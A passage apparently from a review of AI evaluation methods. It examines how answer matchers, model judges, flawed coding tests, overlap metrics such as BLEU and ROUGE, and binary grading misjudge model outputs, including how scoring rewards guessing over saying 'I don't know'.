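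In the audit, grader errors made up about two-thirds of the failures on these two sets, but only 6% on HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, where a model judge does at least part of the grading. The questions also differ, but a gap that large most likely comes from the matchers.

### How often rules reject right answers

A rule-based matcher can go wrong as early as finding the final answer in a response. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that changing only the extraction method can move scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

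A correct answer can fail to match the reference because of differences that a person would hardly notice. *TinyV* (2025) lists cases such as "f(x) = 2 x" against "f(x)=2x", and an interval ending in "+∞" against one ending in "∞". Programmers can write a rule for each of these cases once they know about it. Other cases need context. "3 hours" equals "180 minutes", and 0.5π equals 90° if the question is about angles, but a program that compares symbols has no general way to detect this.

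As a result, the programs reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. A response passes only if the program can show that it matches, so wrong answers rarely pass, but correct answers in a form the program doesn't recognize fail. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error on 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics training sets. It used GPT-4o's grades as the true ones, and these agreed closely with human grades on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the rule-based matchers accepted were correct. But the matchers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest set. On general science questions, one widely used matcher accepted 47% of the correct answers.

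Rule-based matchers reject more correct answers when the answer format is looser. *General-Reasoner* (2025) ran such a matcher on 50,000 answers, across many subjects, that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and the matcher accepted only 22.2% of them. Gemini surely misjudged some answers, but not enough to explain such a low acceptance rate. Lists and free text caused the most rejections.

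If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and the matcher rejects a share *w* of its correct answers, the score is roughly

$$S = a\,(1-w)$$

ignoring the few wrong answers that pass. With the 14% rejection rate that Huang and colleagues found, a model that is right 95% of the time scores about 82%, and nearly three-quarters of its marked failures are correct answers.

A constant *w* would lower every score in proportion and leave the ranking alone. Huang and colleagues found instead that *w* rises as models get stronger. Their explanation is that strong models solve problems whose answers are more complicated, and complicated answers have more equivalent forms. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and loses 20% of its correct answers, while a weaker model is right 80% of the time and loses 8%. The first scores 72% and the second 73.6%. (These numbers are invented, and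 larger than the differences Huang and colleagues observed between models, but the direction is the one they found.)

Published error rates are easy to misread because they use different denominators. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses examined in *TinyV* were correct. This is a share of the rejections, not of the correct answers, so it depends on how many wrong answers the models gave. A matcher would reach the same figure by rejecting a few correct answers from a strong model or many from a weak one.

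*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests answer matchers without needing a person or another model to supply true grades. It rewrites each reference in a way that cannot change the meaning, such as altering the spacing, so any rejection is an error. Across 307,420 verdicts, the four matcher configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of a single software library disagreed on about half of them. These percentages don't estimate how often real responses fail, because the list of rewrites doesn't reflect how often models use each format. But two laboratories using the same questions, references and library could still get quite different scores if their settings differed.

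The same audit also found a matcher that can accept wrong answers. It allows answers to be off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, presumably because it tolerates a small relative error. That tolerance would be sensible for a measured length, but not for a count.

Model judges handle most changes of format much better. VerifyBench, the source of the judges' 96% accuracy cited earlier, is a fairly demanding test of this. Yan and colleagues drew its questions from 41 sources, had 22 models answer them, and had at least two people check each response they kept. Judges still rejected some correct answers, including lists whose values were in a different order from the reference's and expressions that would have matched after simplification. GPT-4o's verdicts were right 95% of the time on numerical answers but 78% on equations.

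Yan and colleagues also assembled a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best judges were right on 88% of these, but the larger models tended to accept wrong answers, which rules rarely do. Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case on MATH problems, where a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based matcher accepted 0% of wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Huang and colleagues got a better balance by using a model to check only the responses that rules had rejected. The share of correct answers accepted rose by about 3 percentage points, and over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

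### Tests that reject working code

The problem is harder in programming benchmarks, since two programs can do the same job without sharing a line. SWE-bench's tests reflect one particular human fix. In 2024, OpenAI tried to clean up the benchmark by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the cleaned version. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 had tests or descriptions so flawed that the problem would be extremely difficult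 or impossible to pass, even for a very capable programmer.

In the largest group, 35.5% of the 138, the tests require details that aren't in the description. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, read Python's type annotations. The human fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. If a solution meets every requirement in the description but gives its function another name, or doesn't need one, the tests crash before they check anything.

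Another 18.8% had tests for features that the task description didn't mention. One task is to fix the mathematics library SymPy so that it finds a missing solution to a type of equation. The original fix dealt with three separate problems, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

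The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the rest. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which suggests there was little left to measure.

Some models could pass them, however. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so it had evidently learned about the real fix in training. A programmer who solves the problem independently therefore fails a test that depends on unstated details, while one who remembers the original answer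 passes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark, done with help from Anthropic's Claude. Its most common finding was that tests were too lenient, but in one task the tests require a mistake. An operator in the software should return true when a value is not on a list, but the tests expect it to return false. The original programmers had made this error and later fixed it, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix.

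A few months later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

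Not all of these faults cause correct solutions to fail. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose lenient tests as the fault, which raise scores. The best models' pass rate had meanwhile reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks were free of faults by the engineers' count, so models must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests could account for about 69 of those. For the rest, the models may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them, or the engineers may have been too strict. A benchmark with this mixture of faults underrates some solutions and overrates others, and readers can't tell which from the total score.

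It is hard to tighten the tests without rejecting correct fixes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a program searching for loopholes found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. When language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of the new tests wrongly rejected the human fix.

### When a judge knows a different answer

A model judge's broad knowledge of the world can help it recognize a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, but can also lead it to disregard the reference, as in the swapped-reference experiment described earlier.

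Lee and colleagues drew their questions from four collections and prepared two responses to each, one to agree with the true reference and one to agree with a false one. Pairing each response with each reference gives four combinations, and a judge that follows its instructions accepts only the two in which they agree. The false reference was sometimes a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and sometimes a plausible mistake. For a question whose true answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the plausible mistake was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

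A judge can score low here in two different ways. If it ignored the reference and graded by its own knowledge, it would accept the true answer and reject the false one. With a false reference, both verdicts violate the instructions, so it would score 0%. If it accepted only answers that were both true and in agreement with the reference, it would reject everything and score 50%. GPT-4o's 49.8% on the science questions, cited earlier, is very close to that. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 36.2%, so it must have accepted at least 28% of the true answers, even though they contradicted the reference.

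These habits have different effects when a benchmark's answer key contains errors. A judge like GPT-4o gives no credit to a model that repeats the key's mistake or to one that corrects it. A judge that overrules the reference, as Llama-3.3-70B sometimes did, can reward the correction.

Several results support the idea that the judges' own knowledge caused the losses. Plausible false references caused smaller losses than random ones. Losses were also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly, than for permanent facts. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the loss nearly disappeared.

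Instructions helped only in part. A more forceful prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 percentage points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss with plausible references but increased it to 66.2 points with random ones.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem. This is true of size alone, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. The conclusion is weaker for models trained to reason before they answer. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while its reasoning version lost 13.8, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections. Judges built on recent reasoning models probably follow the reference most of the time.

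Whether that is an improvement depends on the key. An obedient judge enforces the key's mistakes, as GPT-5 did, but one that is free to overrule the reference will sometimes replace a correct answer with its own mistake. Let *u* be the chance that the judge corrects a wrong reference and *v* the chance that it wrongly overrules a right one. With a key error rate of *e*, letting the judge overrule the reference improves the grading on balance only if

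$$e\,u > (1-e)\,v$$

Suppose the judge corrects 80% of the wrong references. If 3% of references are wrong, as in a carefully checked factual benchmark, the judge must overrule fewer than 2.5% of the right ones to fix more errors than it introduces. If a quarter are wrong, it can overrule up to about 27% of the right ones.

This seems to favor independent judges on the hardest tests, where the keys are worst, but judges are also least likely to answer those questions correctly themselves. Omni-Judge, which accepted GPT-5's fuller answer to the olympiad problem, was wrong in nearly all its other disagreements with GPT-5 mini. On VerifyBench, removing the reference reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-32B's verdicts from 95.8% to 78.9%. It is safer to have the judge grade by the reference but report any conflict for a person to settle, which is roughly how the audits of answer keys used models.

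### True statements labeled as hallucinations

A reference can also be correct but contain too little information to judge an answer. This happens regularly in research on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. To test a program that detects them, researchers need answers labeled true or false. They usually take questions with short reference answers, have a model answer them, and label its answers automatically by comparing them with the references.

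Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, point out that this comparison can use either of two criteria. Under the first, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim the reference does not support. Under the second, it is a hallucination if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is false. For example, if the question is what color the sky is on a clear day and the reference is "blue", the answer "blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination under the first criterion but not the second.

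To see how much this matters, they collected 900 answers from three small models to 300 questions. One person labeled all of them by the second criterion, consulting outside sources where necessary, and a second person independently labeled a third of them. The two agreed 90% of the time. The first person found no hallucination in 499 of the 900 answers.

Seven model judges then labeled the same answers under different instructions. One version defined a hallucination as any claim the reference does not support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 sound answers (76%) under that version. Another version stated that a detail is not false just because the reference omits it, and GPT-5.4 then flagged 76 of them (15%). Further tests with GPT-5-mini showed that the new criterion caused the improvement, since making the first instruction longer and more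 structured did not help.

Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 84 of the sound answers under the first instruction. It seems to have applied the instruction loosely, much as some judges in the swapped-reference experiment did not follow the reference. GPT-5.4 applied the definition more literally, and its labels were far worse for identifying false answers.

The first criterion is right for some tasks, such as summarization, where an answer should contain only what its source supports, even if an added remark is true. Under the second, GPT-5.4 missed 47 of the 401 real hallucinations, compared with 4 under the first, but its total errors fell from 385 to 123. The human labels are also imperfect, and more than a quarter of the answers were harder to label because they had been cut off at a length limit.

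A detector that correctly passes a true but detailed answer loses a point if the benchmark has labeled that answer a hallucination. To test whether the extra detail caused this mislabeling, Valjakka and colleagues deleted it from answers and had them judged again under the first instruction. The share of sound answers flagged as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

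## When the response is better than the reference

Translations, summaries and advice have no single correct answer, unlike a problem that asks for the tension in a rope. Two translators given the same page will produce different texts. Both may be good, and a third translator may do better than either. The stored reference for such a task is one person's attempt, so a different response may be better even if the reference contains no errors.

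### What overlap scores reward

Suppose a newspaper reports that a town's swimming pool will shut in March for roof repairs and reopen on April 4. The reference summary is "The council will close the pool in March to repair the roof". The table shows F1 scores for four other summaries, calculated with the formula given earlier, first on single words and then on pairs of neighboring words. This is roughly how ROUGE works.

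| Summary | Words | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The council will close the roof in March to repair the pool | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| The council will close the pool in March to | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| The council will close the pool in March to repair the roof and reopen it on 4 April | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Roof repairs mean no swimming at the pool during March | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The last summary is accurate and reads well. It has ten words and the reference has twelve, but they share only "roof", "the", "pool" and "March", so its word score is 2 × 4/(10 + 12) = 0.36. The only pair of adjacent words they share is "the pool", so its pair score is 2 × 1/(9 + 11) = 0.10. The first summary wrongly has the council closing the roof to repair the pool, but it gets a perfect word score because it uses exactly the same words as the reference. Even the summary that breaks off in the middle scores higher than the one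 that gives the reopening date, which most swimmers would want to know.

Scoring only recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary, would remove the penalty for including the reopening date. It would also remove the penalty for every other addition, so copying out most of the article would score very well. The reworded summary would still get only 4/12.

A matcher that compares meanings would treat the reworded summary more fairly. It would not solve the problem of the reopening date. A similarity score *s* is highest when the two texts are the same, so for any response *c* and reference *r*,

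$$s(c, r) \le s(r, r)$$

A response that is better than the reference can at best score as well as the reference itself. It usually scores lower, because the improvements make it differ from the reference.

This can also put systems in the wrong order. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and the score is 100 minus the gap in quality between the response and the reference. With a reference at 85, systems at 60 and 80 score 75 and 95, which is the right order. If the weaker system improves to 98, it scores 87 and still ranks second, even though it is now the better system. Real texts differ in many ways besides quality, so real scores won't follow this pattern so neatly. But the example gives a reason to expect overlap scores to work well on weak systems and become less reliable as systems approach the reference.

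### A reference that picked the wrong translation system

Machine translation reached this point early. At WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, teams run their systems on the same texts and people rate the translations. In 2018 and 2019, the English-to-German system with the best automatic score was not the one people rated highest. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), Freitag, Grangier and Caswell investigated whether the references were responsible.

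Freitag and colleagues suspected a habit of human translators, who tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the original. The result, known as translationese, is accurate but a little unnatural. A system that translates just as literally will share more word sequences with such a reference than a system that writes natural German. So the researchers asked linguists to paraphrase the 1,997 reference sentences from 2019 as heavily as they could without changing the meaning, and rescored all 22 competing systems against the paraphrases.

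BLEU agreed better with the human ranking when it used the paraphrases. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when their order is the same, rose from 0.72 to 0.79. For the 2018 systems it rose from 0.75 to 0.91. The gain was clearest among the seven best systems. People liked Facebook's 2019 system best, but BLEU ranked it sixth of the seven with the original reference. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked it first and also put the other six in the human order, apart from ties.

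Freitag and colleagues then compared three versions of a system that differed in how natural their German was. One was trained only on pairs of translated sentences. Another used a second model to rewrite its output in more natural German. The third used back-translation, which adds real German text to the training data and pairs it with English machine translations.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
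|---|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Scoring against the original reference ranked the worst system first. Scoring against the paraphrased reference gave the right order, although the gaps are tiny and three systems would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. This result would be weak without the 2018 and 2019 rankings to support it.

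The matching phrases help explain the difference. With the original reference, Facebook's system matched the German for ", he said." 28 times, more than any other four-word sequence. With the paraphrases, the top matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". A paraphrase breaks up the stock phrases that any literal translation would share, so mostly the content is left to match.

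Human raters gave the paraphrases slightly lower marks for accuracy than the original references (81.8 against 85.3). Freitag and colleagues suspect this is because raters find a literal translation easier to check. If the paraphrases really were less accurate, scoring against them still ranked the systems better, so the style of a reference can matter more than its accuracy. They also say researchers may have discarded good methods because those methods lowered BLEU scores.

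### Summaries that people preferred to the reference

In summarization, the evidence comes from human preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts and the short summaries that came with them. They showed people pairs of summaries, recorded which one each person preferred, and trained a reward model to predict the choice. They then trained a summarizer to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly.

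*A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that people preferred the summaries of a model trained on human preferences over the human-written references 61% of the time. ROUGE cannot register this, since it gives the reference a perfect score and everything else a lower one. Stiennon and colleagues also found that people judged summaries optimized for the reward model's score to be better than summaries optimized for ROUGE. The preference-trained model's summaries of news articles, which it had not been trained to summarize, were nearly as good as the references.

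Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found a sharper conflict between human preferences and reference-based scores. They compared GPT-3, which wrote summaries from an instruction alone, with models trained on the reference summaries of news datasets. People strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but the trained models had much higher ROUGE scores because they had learned to write like the references, and ROUGE measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with the reference.

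Outperforming a reference means little if the reference is poor. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, argued that low-quality references in the standard news datasets had made human writers look worse than they are. They hired freelance writers to produce new summaries, and raters judged the best model's summaries to be about as good as the freelancers'. So part of the models' earlier advantage over references probably came from the poor quality of those references.

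### Human translators against the leading systems

WMT's translators are professionals, which makes its results a stricter comparison. WMT has used more than one method of human rating, so its results are also easy to quote selectively. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines the evaluations in which experts mark each error and its severity. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of the reference passages had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

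Human translators did better in the wider 2024 evaluation. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human references were in the winning group for 7 of 11 language pairs. Raters marked errors and then gave an overall score, and a reference could share the winning group with systems that were not clearly different from it.

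Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the share fell to 6 of 15 in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten pairs, but the results varied widely by language. From English to Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 out of 100 and Gemini, the best system, scored 77.6. From English to Russian, Gemini scored 83.4 and the human translation scored 70.5. Eight other systems also outscored the human translation into Russian.

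Some of this variation reflects the translators rather than the machines. Different agencies handled different languages, and nobody revised the translations as thoroughly as a publisher would. The organizers also deliberately chose difficult texts. They caution that the rankings may partly reflect the raters' taste in style and vocabulary.

The decline did not continue in the 2026 results. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the human ratings from the released data and found human translation from scratch in first place among 44 entries. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation, came eighth if every passage counts equally and second if every document does. The human entries covered only 6 of the 16 language pairs examined, so their averages come from a different mix of texts than most systems' averages do.

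An automatic scorer ranked the two kinds of human work in nearly the opposite way. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), post-edited translations had the best average rank of any entry, at 1.3, while translations from scratch averaged 13.3. The scorer may give better scores to text with the polish of a machine translation, but whatever the reason, its low ranking of the translations from scratch is hard to reconcile with the human ratings.

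The leading systems have therefore matched professional translators in many language pairs without clearly surpassing them. This is already a problem for a similarity score, because it needs a reference that is better than the systems it ranks, and in about half of the pairs nobody can now be sure of having one.

### When physicians edit a model's advice

Advice has a single correct answer even less often than translation does. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, such as whether the response tells the user to seek emergency care, and responses are graded on these criteria instead of against a reference answer. A model judge checks each criterion and adds or subtracts points.

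OpenAI also asked physicians to write the best responses they could to these conversations. Some worked without AI, and others could start from responses by OpenAI's models. Physicians improved on the responses by the September 2024 models, but their versions of the April 2025 models' responses were no better than the originals. The physicians who worked without AI scored well below both.

A benchmark that used the unaided physicians' answers as references would have penalized the newer models for most of what raised their scores. The comparison does not show that the models are better doctors. Lists of criteria favor complete answers, so a physician used to sending patients three sentences will miss points that a model earns by covering everything. The physicians were also doing an unfamiliar task, and the score measures what the response contains, not what happens to a patient who follows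 it.

### Ways to repair the reference

Defenders of references can fairly say that most of these failures come from using only one reference or a poor one. BLEU was designed to use several references. It credits a word sequence up to the highest number of times that sequence appears in any one reference, and it judges length against the reference closest in length. Suppose the pool story has a second reference, "There will be no swimming at the pool during March while the roof is repaired". If each summary is scored against the reference it matches best, the reworded summary's single-word score rises from 0.36 to 0.64. The summary that wrongly says the roof is closed to repair the pool still scores 1.00.

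More references therefore cover more acceptable wordings, provided the wordings differ. *BLEUBERI* (2025) tested BLEU on general instructions, with references that language models had written. BLEU agreed better with human preferences as the number of references grew, especially when stronger models wrote them. Adding references helped less when Freitag and colleagues scored good translation systems. Scoring against all four of their references, two translations and two paraphrases, gave a tau of 0.75, lower than the 0.79 from one paraphrase alone. Literal translations share so many phrases with the ordinary references that adding the paraphrases barely changed the scores.

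Better-written references raise the level of quality at which improvements start to look like errors. Freitag and colleagues had raters choose the more accurate of the two ordinary translations for each sentence, which raised the tau from 0.72 to 0.78. But the combined reference still ranked the three specially built systems in the wrong order, because both translations were literal.

Machines can now write some of these references. WMT (2026) told entrants to its quality-scoring task that any references would be machine translations, either post-edited by people or selected and reviewed by a program. Kanojia and colleagues built references of the second kind from the output of seven models. On passages that also had a human translation, they ranked 30 systems by how much their output overlapped with each reference. The rankings based on the machine-made references agreed with human ratings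 about as well as those based on the human reference, with taus of 0.83 and 0.82.

But the set favored GPT-5.5, which had produced 23% of the references. It had the highest overlap score of any system, though it came eighth in the human ratings. When a model writes the reference, other models score higher for resembling it, much as literal translations score higher against a translator's reference.

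Another approach is to write the reference after seeing the response. An editor corrects only what is wrong with the response, and the score depends on how much the editor had to change. In the pool example, the reworded summary and the one with the reopening date need no changes, so both get full marks. The summary with the pool and the roof swapped needs two words corrected. This approach removes the penalty for being better than a stored text, because the reference is a corrected version of the response itself. *RevisEval* (2024) has a language model revise the response and uses the revision as the reference.

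The method relies on an editor who leaves good text alone, which is difficult for language models. When Kanojia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 post-edit their selected translations, it rewrote more than 99% of the documents under the first two sets of instructions. Under stricter instructions to make minimal edits, it still changed over 98%. If the score counts changes, it penalizes the response for every needless one. If the editor misses a false statement, that statement counts as correct.

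Finally, a judge can use the reference as evidence about the right answer rather than as the text to match. For translation, programs such as xCOMET and MetricX are trained on human ratings to score a translation using both the original text and the reference. Such a program could in principle detect when a translation is better than its reference.

Kim and colleagues tested how well these programs detect errors in a reference by damaging good references in seven ways and scoring the same translations again. A program that checks the reference against the original should not give a translation a higher score with the damaged reference. xCOMET and MetricX did so only 8% and 7% of the time, averaged over all seven kinds of damage, but 27% and 23% of the time when the damage was a changed name, such as Pablo Picasso in place of another painter. The programs evidently do little to check names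 against the original. Changed names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 possible pairs among nine translation systems.

Discarding the reference has its own risks. Kanojia and colleagues selected translations using programs that scored each one against the original text alone. About 145 of the 3,277 selected translations were in the wrong language, often fluent Russian instead of Kazakh or Armenian. Even a mediocre Kazakh reference would have made that mistake obvious.

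### Preferred and accurate

Much of the evidence that responses are better than references consists of people's preferences, and people can prefer a response that is factually wrong. If the pool summary gave the reopening date as April 14, a reader who had not checked the article would like it just as much as the correct version, because the extra detail makes both look more informative. Stiennon and colleagues' 61% shows that people liked the model's summaries more often, but it does not measure how many contained a false claim. People's preferences also have other biases, such as favoring longer answers.

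Professional raters miss errors too. After the 2025 WMT evaluation, a researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 documents translated from English into Serbian. Kocmi and colleagues report that the official raters had left some nonexistent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. The researcher also recorded passages that were exceptionally natural and kept the full meaning. A system called GemTrans had the largest share of words in such passages, 5.7%, compared with about 4.2% for the human translator. But it also had errors in 9.6% of its words, many of them in grammatical agreement.

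A reader might well choose GemTrans for its natural phrasing, but not if they were counting errors. In this recheck, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human translation on errors as well as on overall score, so its lead in Serbian probably isn't only a matter of taste. One person did the recheck, on 40 documents, but they compared each translation with its source, which people don't have to do to say which translation they prefer.

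## How grading punishes "I don't know" and hedged answers

Under binary grading, "I don't know" scores the same 0 as a false answer. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are

$$E[\text{answer}] = 1\cdot p + 0\cdot(1-p) = p, \qquad E[\text{abstain}] = 0$$

so answering scores higher on average whenever *p* is above 0. A model that has no idea when someone was born still has one chance in 365 if it names a date, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Over 365 such questions it can expect one point and 364 false birthdays.

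The effect also matters at more ordinary levels of doubt. Suppose two well-calibrated models with identical knowledge take a test of 100 questions.

| Confidence in the best answer | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 27 |

The bold model answers everything and gets 63 right and 37 wrong. The careful model abstains when its confidence is below 50%, so it gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and leaves 30 blank. Binary grading puts the bold model three points ahead, even though it makes 27 more false statements. When the careful model answers, it is right 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the bold model, but the score doesn't reflect this. Even if the careful model learned two of the answers it now leaves blank, it would still rank second. If it answered only when its confidence was at least 90%, its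 score would fall to 48.

### The proof and its conditions

Kalai and colleagues state in Observation 1 of their 2025 preprint that, under binary grading, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever a model believes about the correct answer. They repeat the result in the version that *Nature* published in 2026.

The result holds when the grader gives only 0 or 1, every abstention gets 0, and at least one other response gets 1. The number of plausible responses must also be finite, and the model must know the grading rules but not which responses are correct.

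To prove this, suppose there are *n* plausible answers, not counting abstentions. At least one of them is correct, so the probabilities the model gives to each being correct must add up to at least 1. The most probable answer therefore has a probability of at least 1/*n*, so giving it has an expected score above 0, while abstaining earns 0. Even a poorly calibrated model that is wrong about everything would expect more points from answering.

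Some tests don't meet these conditions. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people seen running from an explosion probably planted the bomb. The answer key lists "I don't know" as correct for that question, so abstaining earns the point. The proof also covers only the expected score on a test. It doesn't show that any particular model guesses, or that guessing gains much. A guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right gains so little that almost any penalty for errors would cancel the gain.

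### How popular benchmarks treat abstention

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent leaderboards to find out how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, and the other two belong to SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Of the ten benchmarks the four leaderboards cover, nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include two sets of mathematics problems and multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which don't offer "I don't know" as an option. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

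The tenth, WildBench, has a model judge grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some faults, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" may score below an answer containing a falsehood, but they did not test this by submitting such replies.

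Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but they were among the most widely quoted at the time, and most of their grading rules leave little room for dispute. The weakest example is IFEval, which asks for text that follows rules such as avoiding commas. A model needs little factual knowledge to do this, so it hardly matters that abstaining earns no points.

A benchmark can record doubt without giving credit for it. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues note that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question falsely with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero. SimpleQA grades unattempted questions separately, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers with as few incorrect ones as possible, but developers still often quote only the accuracy.

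### Two models on SimpleQA

The full figures for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show how much of the gap in their accuracy comes from guessing. Kalai and colleagues published results on OpenAI's website in 2025 and ran the test again for the *Nature* paper. In the second run, they also tried telling the model that only correct answers earn credit, so it should guess if unsure.

| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
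|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| 2026 | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| 2026, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| 2026, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini by 2 points in one run and 4.6 in the other. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. So o4-mini led because it was more willing to guess, not because it knew more.

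The last rows also let us estimate how accurate GPT-5-mini's withheld answers would have been. With the instruction, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred, and got roughly 6 of them right and 56 wrong. If we assume that it simply added these answers to the ones it gave before, which is only approximately true, it was right on about 9% of the questions it would otherwise have left blank, so it had good reason to be unsure. It made nine or ten false statements for each extra point, nearly the same ratio as in the invented test above.

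Deducting just a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking on the ordinary questions, putting GPT-5-mini first in both runs.

### Questions that stay unanswerable

Even as models learn more, they will still have to choose between guessing and abstaining, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. This is true even though some models already get close to 100% on SimpleQA, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody may have published the birthday a question asks for, or the question may leave out something needed to settle it, like the physics problem about an electron that gave no distance or speed. Searching the web doesn't help when the web doesn't have the answer, and binary grading still favors a guess when a search fails. Computer science has harder limits. No program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will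 eventually stop. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use this to argue that false answers are inevitable, but their proof assumes a model that must reply yes or no every time. A model that may abstain can avoid the false answers by leaving some questions open.

Models do not reliably detect when a question is missing context. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) included questions that didn't specify what they referred to, so models had to choose a meaning to answer them. Of the 471 answers models attempted, 52% were wrong, and only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first.

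### Answers that admit doubt

A hedge seems to offer a way out, because "probably 1974" gives the matcher something to compare and also warns the reader. How it scores depends on the matcher. Let *d* be the share of correct answers that a judge accepts when they are plain but rejects when they carry a hedge. Ignoring wrong answers that the judge accepts by mistake, a plain answer earns *p* on average and a hedged one earns

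$$p\,(1-d)$$

With an impartial judge *d* is 0, and hedging earns nothing extra. With any bias against hedges, it costs points.

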